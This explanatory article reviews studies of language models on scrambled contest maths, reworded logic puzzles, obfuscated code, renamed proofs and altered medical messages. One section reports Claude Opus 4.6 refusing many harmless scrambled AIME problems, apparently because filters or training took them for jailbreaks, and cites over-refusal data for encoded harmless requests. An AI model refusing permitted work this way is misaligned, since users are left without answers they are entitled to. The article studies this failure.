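*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave language models scrambled problems from AIME, a contest for strong US high-school students, along with instructions for undoing the scrambling. The models had to restore each problem before solving it, whereas people can solve a respelled language puzzle without restoring the original spelling. Two leading models lost little accuracy, and several smaller ones lost about half of theirs. A third leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, declined to attempt many of the problems.

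### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

The benchmark uses the 2024 and 2025 contests, each with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers. It changes the problems in 13 ways, which fall into four groups. The examples here start from "Find the sum of 3 and 4".

| Group | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Double negatives, swapped opposites, or meaningless wrappers around words | Find the 5(sum) of 3 and 4, where "5(sum)" means "sum" |
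| Interleaving | A second problem mixed in by line, word or character | Find Multiply the 5 sum by of 6 3 Multiply and 5 4 by |
| Reversal | The order of sentences, of words, or of letters inside each word | 4 and 3 of sum the Find (words); dniF eht mus fo 3 dna 4 (letters) |
| Grid | The text follows a path through rows and columns | Shown below |

In the interleaving example, the second problem, "Multiply 5 by 6", is shorter than the first, so it starts again when it runs out. The model has to solve only the first problem. Text mixed character by character is much harder to read. For example, "Find the" and "Multiply" become "FMiunldt itphley".

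Two of the four grids are called snakes. In the first snake below, the text runs left to right along the top row, right to left along the next, and so on. In the second, it runs down the first column and up the next. Underscores stand for spaces, and a dot fills the last cell.

```
Find_the        Fthm__a.
_fo_mus_        i_euo3n4
3_and_4.        nd_sf_d_
```

The other two grids place the text in a zigzag across several rows or clockwise around the edge of a rectangle.

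Golikov and colleagues wrote programs that restored the original text from every version, so the encodings lost no information. Their prompts explained each rule in plain English, except for double negatives, which need no explanation, and told the model to restore the problem before solving it. The team also added spaces after some backslashes in the mathematical notation, because reversed text might otherwise contain `\b`, which some programs treat as a backspace. They did the same to the unscrambled problems.

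Besides hiding words, the wrappers can conflict with ordinary notation. "7(p)" normally means seven times p, but in one of the benchmark's examples it means just p, and p² becomes "7(p)" raised to the power "9(2)". A model has to ignore the usual meaning of the brackets as well as look up the definitions, which are in the middle of the problem.

### Where accuracy fell

The team tested eight reasoning models. Each commercial model attempted every problem eight times, and each open-weight model 16 times. On average, the changes lowered accuracy by 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47% for Qwen3-30B and 55% for Nemotron-7B. These figures are probably relative to each model's original accuracy, not percentage points, because the paper also reports drops of 100% for open-weight models on some changes. A drop of 100 percentage points would require a perfect score on the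 original problems.

Size, training and reasoning effort could all explain what Golikov and colleagues describe as a gap between commercial and open-weight models. The open-weight models they tested had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, and did not include the largest available at the time. GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting.

All the models did fairly well on substitutions. The open-weight models did worst on reversals and grids, and both Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero on character-by-character interleaving and on the zigzag grid. Golikov and colleagues attribute these failures to how the text splits into tokens. Reversing the order of words leaves each word whole, so the model still receives mostly familiar tokens. Reversing letters turns "the" into "eht", which usually splits into smaller tokens, as a typo does. The model can reverse these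 tokens only if it has learned how each one is spelled. With interleaved characters, a single token may contain letters from both problems.

Unfamiliar tokens make the task harder, but they can't be the whole cause. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also work with tokens, and Zheng and colleagues found that even small models could read normal text that had been split into tokens in an unusual way. But the letters in those experiments stayed in their normal order, so the models did not have to rearrange them.

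The two snakes contain exactly the same characters, but on the 2024 problems Gemini scored 98% when the text ran along rows and 65% when it ran along columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% on the row version and about 1% on the column version. Golikov and colleagues suggest that models struggle with columns because they learn from text that runs in one direction. The row version also keeps many more words intact. In the small example, "Find the" and "3 and 4" are still readable in the row version, while the column version has no whole word longer than one character. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from following a path through a grid and how much comes from broken tokens.

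### Decoding and solving

A wrong answer to an encoded problem may come from bad decoding or bad mathematics. If a model never solves a problem that it has restored incorrectly, then

accuracy on encoded problems = share restored correctly × accuracy on the restored problems.

Gemini scored 98% on rows, which shows that it can solve nearly all the 2024 problems once it has read them. If it also solved 98% of the column problems it restored, it would need to restore about two thirds of the column problems to score 65%. But it could get the same score by restoring every problem and then reasoning less well, perhaps because the decoding had filled its working with stray letters. Comparing the restored text with the original would distinguish these cases, as would giving the model the restored text in a fresh conversation.

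The assumption behind the formula may not always hold. The problems were online before the newest models came out, so once a model has decoded a few phrases, it might recognise the problem and recall the answer. The Cambridge experiment with garbled programming problems found signs of this kind of recall. A high score on AIME 2024 therefore doesn't prove that the model worked out every answer.

The limit on reply length also affects the scores. A reply, including the written reasoning, could have at most about 32,000 tokens, and an unfinished reply counted as wrong. Decoding uses some of these tokens, especially if the model writes out the text letter by letter. When text ran around a rectangle, Nemotron-7B's replies averaged 27,000 tokens and none was correct, and many probably reached the limit. Golikov and colleagues describe such replies as unproductive loops. If so, a higher limit would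 not have helped, but checking this would require repeating the test with one.

The 32,000-token limit can't explain Qwen3-30B's failure on columns. Its replies there averaged about 13,000 tokens, so at most 13/32 of them (about 41%) could have reached the limit, even if all the others were empty. At least 59% therefore ended before the limit, yet only about 1% of all replies were correct.

Golikov and colleagues also tried to remove decoding from the test. They gave models several unscrambled problems in one prompt, asked for all the answers and scored only the last. The limit was higher this time, at 128,000 tokens. Every open-weight model they tested did worse on the last problem as the number of earlier problems grew. The commercial models held up better, but because of the cost, the team tested them only on prompts of one or four problems.

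The team's explanation is that a model's earlier reasoning distracts it. When a model produces a token, each part of its attention mechanism spreads a total weight of 1 over the tokens that came before. If A(t, j) is the weight that token t gives to an earlier token j, then the share of attention going to a region R of the text is

μ(t) = Σ A(t, j), summed over all j in R.

The researchers calculated this share for the instructions, the earlier problems with their solutions, and the current problem. Since the total is fixed, any weight on earlier problems leaves less for the current one. That makes distraction plausible, but a model can give some weight to irrelevant text without making a mistake because of it. The model might also have put less effort into later problems, or run out of tokens before reaching the last one.

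The test shows that long working can lower these models' performance even when there is nothing to decode, but not how much of the loss on encoded problems comes from this. The two situations are not closely comparable, because solving three contest problems before the target one usually takes far more text than restoring a single paragraph. The comparison between rows and columns is more informative about decoding, because the mathematics is the same in both. A rewrite that needs no decoding would avoid the difficulty, since the model could start on the mathematics immediately.

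Decoding can be hard for models even when they have no problem to solve afterwards. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models only on decrypting messages, with methods that included reversed text, swapped pairs of letters and classical ciphers. The best model scored 45.14 in April 2025, well before GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Telling a model the encoding rule removes part of the difficulty. *Rashid* (2026) gave a model text in a cipher that replaces each letter with another, without saying which letters had changed or what the language was. The model did not break the cipher, and consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French. But the rule alone may not be enough. *Rashid* cites a 2025 finding by Guo and colleagues that models could not reliably reason in simple ciphers even when the prompt supplied the rule.

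### Probable text is easier to decode

Earlier experiments found that accuracy also depends on how probable the hidden text is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Its accuracy was 51% when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. They also asked it to put reversed words back in order, and reversal is one of the AIME changes. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

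These results are odd, because a program could do both tasks without knowing any English. When the rule is known and reversible, only one original fits the encoded text, so it shouldn't matter how common that original is. But a model that misreads some letters, like a reader of badly damaged text, tends towards the most common original that seems to fit.

In one example, GPT-4 was asked to decode the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter moved 12 places. It replied "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The reply has the right number of words, and some of them are correct, but much of it is fluent and made up. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly when each letter was moved 13 places. That shift, known as rot-13, is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12.

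McCoy and colleagues argue that this comes from the way language models learn. The models are trained mostly to predict the next word of ordinary text, so they favour probable words even when a task requires improbable ones. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's o1 to test whether further training in reasoning would remove the effect. They found that o1-preview decoded 92% of the most probable messages but only 47% of the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens on the improbable ones.

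Reasoning had a clearer effect on the gap between common and rare ciphers. On the standard test, o1-preview was about as accurate with a shift of 12 as with the more common shift of 13, although it used far more tokens for the shift of 12. When the hidden text was less probable, the model was also less accurate with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13.

A similar tendency could cause models to misread numbers in AIME problems. Contest problems are full of stock phrases, such as "relatively prime positive integers", which a model could restore from a few correct letters. Numbers can't be restored this way, so a model that decodes partly by guesswork might produce a fluent problem with one wrong digit. Golikov and colleagues didn't vary how probable the hidden text was, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.4 still has this weakness. Its small average drop suggests that such errors were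 at least uncommon on these problems.

### Harmless problems that Claude declined

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 41.7% of its accuracy on average, nearly as much as Qwen3-30B. After examining its replies, Golikov and colleagues attributed the loss to refusals rather than poor reasoning, since Claude had refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Their chart uses the same shading for refusals and failed answers, so it does not show exactly how much of the loss came from each.

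They suggest, but did not test, that safety filters had misclassified the scrambled mathematics as a jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, warns in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* that "cipher-like content" can trigger its filters even in legitimate requests. The warning concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, whose filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's examples of risky content are strings in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), hexadecimal sequences and similar data, none of which closely resembles a maths problem with its words reversed.

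Anthropic's advice to app users makes the explanation slightly less convincing. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* recommends surrounding encoded text with context about how and why it is used. The benchmark's prompts already included decoding instructions and a statement that the text contained a maths problem.

The refusals could also have come from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, since the Claude 4 models, replies stopped by a filter have carried a "refusal" marker in the data sent to developers, while refusals written by the model arrive as ordinary text. Golikov and colleagues could therefore have counted each kind, but they do not report doing so.

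Models sometimes refuse encoded requests that they would answer in plain text. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmless requests to each of four small open-weight models. They then replaced letters in the requests with lookalikes from other alphabets and added a template saying that the text was encoded and asking the model to work with it. As a control, they put the unchanged text in the same template. The table shows how often each model refused.

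| Model | Plain text | Unchanged text in the template | Encoded text in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 12% | 64% |

The models could decode the lookalike letters in 88% to 98% of cases, so inability to read the text does not explain most of the refusals. The template caused most of the increase for Llama and Tülu, while the changed letters caused most of it for Qwen and Mistral. Refusal rates also depended on the type of encoding. When Zhang and colleagues used bold mathematical letters instead of lookalikes, Llama refused 41% of the harmless requests and Tülu only 6%.

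Unlike AIME problems, these requests were close in subject to harmful ones, so the same models might refuse encoded mathematics less often. The control is still relevant to Claude, since the wording of the benchmark's instructions might have contributed to its refusals. The instructions can't have been enough by themselves, because twelve of the 13 changes came with decoding rules, and Claude would have lost at least 92% of its accuracy if those rules always led to a refusal. It may have reacted to the combination of the instructions and the scrambled symbols. Putting the same instructions around unscrambled problems would help show whether it did.

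Ordinary tests of excessive caution would have missed the problem, because a model can be very good at recognising harmless requests in plain English and still decline a geometry problem written backwards. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes a test of 70,000 harmless prompts written to be harder to recognise as harmless. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04% of them, compared with 8.5% for Sonnet 4.5. All of these prompts were in English, and the difficulty came from context, such as a long account of why a student needed some medical information.

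How to score these refusals depends on what robustness means. Suppose a model receives 100 encoded problems, declines 50 and solves 48 of the others. Counting refusals as wrong gives 48%, and leaving them out gives 96%. The first figure measures how often a user will get a correct answer. The second is closer to a measure of the model's ability to decode and solve problems, but it overstates that ability if the model declines the hardest ones. If Claude mainly refused problems with scrambled characters, as the paper reports, its remaining answers would come mostly from easier encodings such as substitutions.

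A refusal is a failure for someone who needs the answer to a harmless problem. Unlike a wrong answer, though, it shows the user that they have no answer, so they can rephrase the prompt or try another model. To fix its wrong answers, Qwen3-30B would need to become better at decoding, while Claude might only need a more precise filter or less cautious training to reduce its refusals. Combining refusals and wrong answers in an average drop makes Claude and Qwen look about equally fragile, even though they failed for different reasons. Publishing the refusal rate beside the accuracy, separately for each kind of change, would avoid this.

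Developers accept some refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says its filters block some harmless requests that fall within a "safety margin" around harmful content, and it set a larger margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company has also developed a two-stage filter, in which a quick first check passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them outright. The larger margin should increase false alarms while the second check should reduce them, so it is hard to predict how a newer Claude model would treat the scrambled problems.

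No one seems to have published results on this benchmark for models later than GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Model switching would complicate tests of the newest Claude models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, a less capable Opus model may answer instead. The page lists cybersecurity, biology and some AI development among the blocked subjects and does not mention encoded text. Switching is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who use the models through their own programs have to turn it on. If they did so for a benchmark, wrongly blocked maths problems would no longer produce refusals, and some answers recorded for Fable could come from Opus.

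## Logic puzzles and proofs with familiar names and forms removed

In Golikov and colleagues' experiments, models had to decode each contest problem before trying to solve it. Other experiments kept the text readable and removed only the familiar names or phrasing. Their results seem to conflict. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its accuracy on a set of rewritten logic puzzles, but showed no clear loss on formal proofs in which random characters had replaced the names.

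### Puzzles rewritten to keep the answer

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, tested models on LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions. They rewrote puzzles from aptitude-test websites and an existing set of logic problems in ways meant to leave the answers unchanged, using GPT-4o for much of the rewriting.

| Task | Questions | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
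| Logic | 272 | Humans are mammals | It is false that if some entity is not an animal, some human is not a mammal |
| Family relations | 300 | A is the brother of B | A is the sister-in-law's husband of B |
| Number series | 284 | 516 | Jupiter Mercury Saturn |
| Directions | 252 | Walk 5 km north, then 3 east | Walk 6 km north, 4 east, 6 south, 3 east, 4 west, then 5 north |

The family puzzles have a second, harder level with longer descriptions, such as "great-grandfather's only grandson" instead of "father". Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on the original and rewritten questions. The next table shows three models' accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

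| Accuracy, original → rewritten (%) | GPT-5 | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 | 86 → 74 |
| Family relations, level 1 | 52 → 46 | 69 → 59 | 57 → 37 |
| Family relations, level 2 | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 | 57 → 27 |
| Number series | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 | 24 → 4 |
| Directions | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 | 29 → 14 |

Borah and colleagues report that accuracy fell from its original level by an average of 47% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-5 and 22% for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In percentage points, GPT-5 lost the most, an average of 21, compared with 18 for GPT-4o and 16 for o4-mini. GPT-4o's relative fall is so large partly because its original accuracy was low. On number series, for example, it lost 20 points, which was more than 80% of its original score.

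Some of the original scores are surprisingly low for such easy puzzles. GPT-5 solved only 52% of the family puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model, solved 15% of the number series. The scoring rule may partly explain this, since an answer had to match the key exactly apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing. The key for one directions puzzle is "5.83 km away, North-East", so "5.83 km north-east" would be marked wrong. A few worked examples raised GPT-5's score on the original family puzzles from 52% to 73%, perhaps because they showed the expected form of answer.

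Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss of accuracy on rewritten questions from 27% to 19%. On the logic questions, the gap narrowed mainly because accuracy on the originals fell from 98% to 82%, while accuracy on the rewritten versions rose by only five points.

### Rewrites that changed the problem

Models probably didn't have to guess which number each planet stood for. The task description printed with GPT-5's replies includes the correct key, and GPT-5 used it to decode and solve a series. The paper's main example doesn't match that key, probably by mistake. It turns 2, 4, 6, 8 into Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, which makes Jupiter 6 and Saturn 8. In the key, which the team's program used, the numbers run from 0 for the Sun to 9 for Pluto, so Jupiter is 5 and Saturn is 6.

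The same description includes a key for a second disguise, which replaces digits with 32-character codes that nobody could work out by reasoning. It has no key for a third, which replaces each planet's name with the sum of its letters' computer codes, so that Mars becomes 403. Without a key, a model would have to guess both that the numbers stood for planets and what the planets stood for.

There are more serious faults in the other tasks. Borah and colleagues print one incorrect GPT-5 reply for each of the four tasks, and three of them follow from rewrites that changed the problem:

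- In a family puzzle, a person called V describes a boy as the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. The rewrite replaces "grandfather" with the phrase for "father". The boy is now V's son or, if V is a woman, her nephew. GPT-5 answered "son", but the key still has "brother".
- In a directions puzzle, two men set off in opposite directions and turn after every kilometre, one always left and the other always right. They meet after 3 km. The rewrite adds a dog, a pond and a milkman, but as printed it omits the opposite directions. GPT-5 assumed that both men started north and answered 4 km, which is correct on that assumption.
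- In a logic question, any game that sells over a million copies enters a top-ten list. The rewrite makes those sales necessary for a place on the list instead of sufficient. GPT-5 pointed out that a game with such sales need not be on the list, and Borah and colleagues count this as an error.

The fourth reply contains a real mistake. GPT-5 worked out that the missing number in a series was 31, but answered with the number that would follow the last one.

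Two people checked every rewrite and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was at least 0.88), but both could have missed the same fault. For the logic questions, a theorem prover also checked the formulas, but the models received English versions, which could contain errors that the formulas did not.

Four chosen examples can't show how common such faults are. But if many logic rewrites reversed a rule, they would most hurt the scores of models that read carefully. That could help explain why GPT-5 scored 56% on the rewritten logic questions while GPT-4o, a weaker model, scored 74%. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it wrote the rewrites.

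### Extra steps and signs of memorisation

Even a faithful rewrite can make a puzzle harder by adding steps. The directions example in the table goes from two moves to six. A model that made a mistake on 5% of moves would solve about 90% of two-move puzzles and 74% of six-move ones, even if it did not rely on familiar wording. The family puzzles also gain links, and the instructions to GPT-4o for the logic questions required at least four transformations of each premise. The respelled language puzzles, however, needed the same reasoning as the originals.

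The undergraduates' scores show that people can solve the rewritten puzzles, but not that the two versions are equally hard, because a moderate increase in difficulty might not lower a score that is already close to 100%. A better control would be a set of plainly worded puzzles with the same number of steps.

Borah and colleagues also argue that rewriting makes models rely more on memorised text. They applied a statistical test to Llama-3.1-8B that judges whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The score was 55% to 60% for the original family puzzles and up to 82% for the rewritten ones, where 50% is no better than chance. But the rewritten puzzles were new, so the model could hardly have memorised them. The higher score more likely reflects their unusual style.

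In an earlier experiment, reported in *ObfusQAte*, an overlapping team (Ghosh, Borah and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with the same test and model. When they rewrote factual questions more heavily, the score fell from 47–55% to 38–44%. They took this as a sign that the model was unfamiliar with the new versions, which seems more plausible.

### Factual questions asked indirectly

The *ObfusQAte* dataset contains 1,024 questions, counting the originals and three rewrites of each. The first rewrite replaces names with descriptions, so a question about who invented the telephone becomes one about who gave us the ability to talk across long distances. The second adds plausible wrong answers, such as Thomas Edison. The third surrounds the question with background detail. The originals average 12 tokens, and the three rewrites average 42, 62 and 116.

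| Accuracy (%) | Original | Descriptions | Wrong answers added | Background added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 46.5 | 25.8 | 30.1 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 84.4 | 55.9 | 32.4 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9 | 36.7 | 26.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 75.0 | 54.3 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.3 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, step by step | 78.9 | 50.8 | 33.6 | 35.5 |

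Gemini wrote the rewritten questions but could not answer most of them. Step-by-step prompting raised accuracy on these questions by about five points on average across the five models tested on the full set. The prompt also told models to strip out distractions and recover the original question, so the gain may not have come from reasoning alone. Even with this prompt, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested on a smaller sample, fell from 82% to 41% when the question included wrong answers.

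More reasoning can't produce the expected answer when a rewrite has changed the question. In one case, "What is the capital of Australia?" became a question about whether the capital has more people than one city or rivals another, but the expected answer was still "Canberra". Another rewrite, of a question about who wrote *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes*, describes Anita Loos as a "contemporary" of the author, which rules her out even though she is the correct answer.

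The instructions for the third kind of rewrite called for "incorrect facts that might seem plausible", although human reviewers were supposed to correct factual errors. The scores therefore depend on how well models handle indirect wording, how easily false statements mislead them, and how many questions were broken, which is unknown.

### Program code without helpful names

Changes to program code are easier to verify, because running both versions shows whether they do the same thing. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) tested four small open-weight models on Java programs from two benchmarks, HumanEval-X and CruxEval-X. They ran the altered programs and kept only those that behaved like the original. The models then judged whether statements about a program's output were true.

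Altering the code lowered average accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows how each kind of change affected Qwen2.5-7B, with and without attention steering, the team's remedy.

| Accuracy (%) | HumanEval-X | With steering | CruxEval-X | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 76.5 | – | 83.1 | – |
| Names replaced | 40.2 | 78.3 | 74.5 | 85.5 |
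| Useless code added | 70.5 | 76.8 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Order of execution disguised | 73.3 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 76.1 |
| Functions called indirectly | 72.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |

Replacing names adds no steps to a program, but it did by far the most damage on HumanEval-X, where the names are informative. The name `vowelsCount`, for example, describes what the function does. The printed CruxEval-X example uses a function called `f`, so if that is typical, replacing names removed less information there. Guessing would give about 50% if true and false statements were equally common, so the score of 40.2% suggests that the model was misled or failed to give a valid answer. Rong and colleagues found incoherent replies much more often among the model's wrong answers than among its correct ones.

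Helpful names also let a model answer without tracing the code. When a function was called `binomialCoefficient`, a model recognised the formula and answered directly. With the name removed and useless code added, it traced the program line by line and reached the same answer. Among Qwen2.5-7B's correct replies, explanations averaged 117 tokens for original code and 135 for altered code.

Attention steering encourages a model to concentrate on the relevant parts of the program. Program-analysis software first finds the lines that depend on the input and also affect the output, and gives each token k a relevance score p(k). If the model originally gives that token an attention weight of A(k), the new weight is

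A′(k) = A(k)(p(k) + ε)^β / Σⱼ A(j)(p(j) + ε)^β,

where β sets the strength of the steering and ε is a small constant. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and relevance scores of 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1 and ε close to zero, their new weights are about 0.8 and 0.2. The method makes this adjustment in only some of the model's later layers and does not retrain it.

Steering recovered between 28% and 107% of the lost accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. A recovery above 100% means the model did better on altered code with steering than on original code without it. Steering might also have helped on the original code, so these figures may overstate how much of the loss caused by the alterations it reversed. Prompting the model to focus on the same parts of the code was generally less effective than steering and sometimes lowered accuracy.

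In a small follow-up test, steering did not help when the change was inside a single expression, such as replacing `a+b` with the equivalent `(a^b)+2*(a&b)`. Accuracy was 67.2% without steering and 67.1% with it. The model could already locate the expression but still had to work out what it meant.

### Proofs with random names

The Natural Number Game teaches people to write proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Players start with a few basic rules about whole numbers and use them to prove further facts. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, gave five models 68 problems from the game and replaced the names in them with increasingly random characters.

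In the original game, `add_zero` is the rule that a + 0 = a. When the names are fully randomised, the rule might be called `kW3q` and another symbol might replace the plus sign. The prompt gave the models everything they needed: the renamed definitions, all the theorems proved so far and the permitted proof commands. There were five levels of renaming besides the original, and each model attempted every problem five times at each level.

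Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not for GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write formal proofs. All five took significantly longer to reply. Li concludes that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy and that the other two had relied on familiar names.

The first conclusion is a little too strong. Li gives the accuracies only in a graph, and the p-value for GPT-5 was 0.086, which does not rule out a real drop. The test was also for any difference in accuracy between the levels, not for a steady fall. According to Li, partial renaming sometimes did more harm than complete renaming, perhaps because half-recognisable names were misleading.

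A simpler explanation could also account for the results behind the second conclusion. A single wrong character in a random name makes a Lean proof fail, so GPT-4o and Claude may have found the right argument but copied a name incorrectly. Random strings also usually take more tokens to write than ordinary words, so longer replies don't necessarily mean more reasoning. That could explain why even GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, slowed down.

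Changing the form of a statement can matter more than changing its names. Li found no clear loss for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 when names were changed, but Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, found that its success varied greatly between equivalent versions of a theorem, which they made by reordering terms, changing the notation or making simple algebraic changes. The model solved some theorems almost every time in one version and almost never in another. One extra algebraic step is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

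Their remedy is to divide a fixed number of attempts among several equivalent versions and accept any proof that Lean verifies. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on one version and never on another. Eight attempts at the second version would all fail, but four attempts at each would almost certainly produce a proof. Splitting the attempts improved both overall success and consistency, but it requires a reliable way to check answers, which doesn't exist for most ordinary questions.

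### How problem length and reasoning time affect the results

Li's experiment avoids several of the problems with LogiQAte. Renaming adds no logical steps, the prompt defines every new name, and Lean's check of the answers doesn't depend on their wording. These differences could explain much of the contrast in GPT-5's results. But GPT-5 also lost accuracy in another experiment with the same advantages.

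Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on planning tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt gave formal definitions of the possible actions, the starting position and the goal. They then replaced all the names of actions, objects and relations with random strings. A program checked whether each plan worked.

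| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Original names | Random names | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which showed no clear loss on Li's proofs, both lost a lot here. One likely reason is that some plans ran to hundreds of steps, and a single wrong name could spoil the whole plan. Shorter tasks seem to be much easier. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of tasks across four sets from PlanBench, an older benchmark. Two of those sets had disguised names. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks use at most five blocks, while Corrêa and colleagues used up to 477.

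Reasoning time probably matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. A model may be able to make up for missing names by tracking the definitions more carefully, but only while it has tokens left. This would fit the longer explanations for altered Java code. It would also mean that how much renaming appears to hurt performance depends on the token limit and reasoning setting, which differ between experiments.

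A model might instead recognise the familiar problem behind the random names. Li saw no sign of this in the proofs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight kinds of planning task in its reasoning, from their structure alone. Recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, since with random names it solved seven fewer tasks both across the four kinds it recognised and across the other four.

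## Medical questions and requests written the way users write them

People send models messages with typos, hedges and exclamation marks, and they often mention an important detail only later in the conversation. This is much more common than asking a model to plan with random names or read a problem backwards. Several teams have tested how these everyday variations affect answers, many of them using medical questions.

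Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested five older models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a large set of multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are general-purpose models, while BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT specialise in medical text. One kind of change to the questions replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". The other reordered sentences and could also swap phrases for related ones.

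On the original questions, 98% to 99% of replies were valid. That share fell by 2 to 3 percentage points with synonyms and by 5 to 6 with reordering. In the paper's one worked example, a 72-year-old smoker has a cough and wheezing. The model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from both the original text and the synonym version, though it broke the required output format on the latter. After reordering, it diagnosed pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs.

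Alkaeed does not report how often diagnoses changed. The conclusion describes the fall in valid replies as a fall in accuracy, but 99% accuracy would be very surprising for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and BioBERT was not built to write replies. Alkaeed also warns of incorrect dosages in the abstract but gives no figures for them. Some of the synonyms are doubtful, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body.

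### Patient messages in different styles

In a larger experiment, *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), a team at MIT used about 200 cases containing messages from patients. Some came from Reddit, and others paired a cancer patient's question with a summary written by GPT-4. The team altered each case in nine ways and gave all the versions to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

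The team recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised a clinic visit, and whether it advised a test or referral. The models' output was partly random, so the team also repeated the original messages and subtracted the changes that occurred even when the wording stayed the same. The table gives the remaining effect on advice about managing at home, in percentage points. The last column covers only patients who clinicians said needed more care.

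| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Answers to the other two questions usually changed less. Extra spaces, for example, changed advice about clinic visits by 0.9 points and advice about tests by 0.3.

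Gourabathina and colleagues also had the models diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average. The average loss was almost the same when the model read a written case (7.5 points) as in a conversation over several turns (7.6 points), although the researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation.

### How medical students reacted

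Clinicians supplied the correct answers for the patient messages but never read the altered versions. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team had 36 medical students read original and altered cases and answer the same three questions. They concluded that changes in gender and style affected models more than they affected people.

This conclusion depends on a measure called mutual information, which captures how well the answers before a change predict the answers after it:

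MI = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

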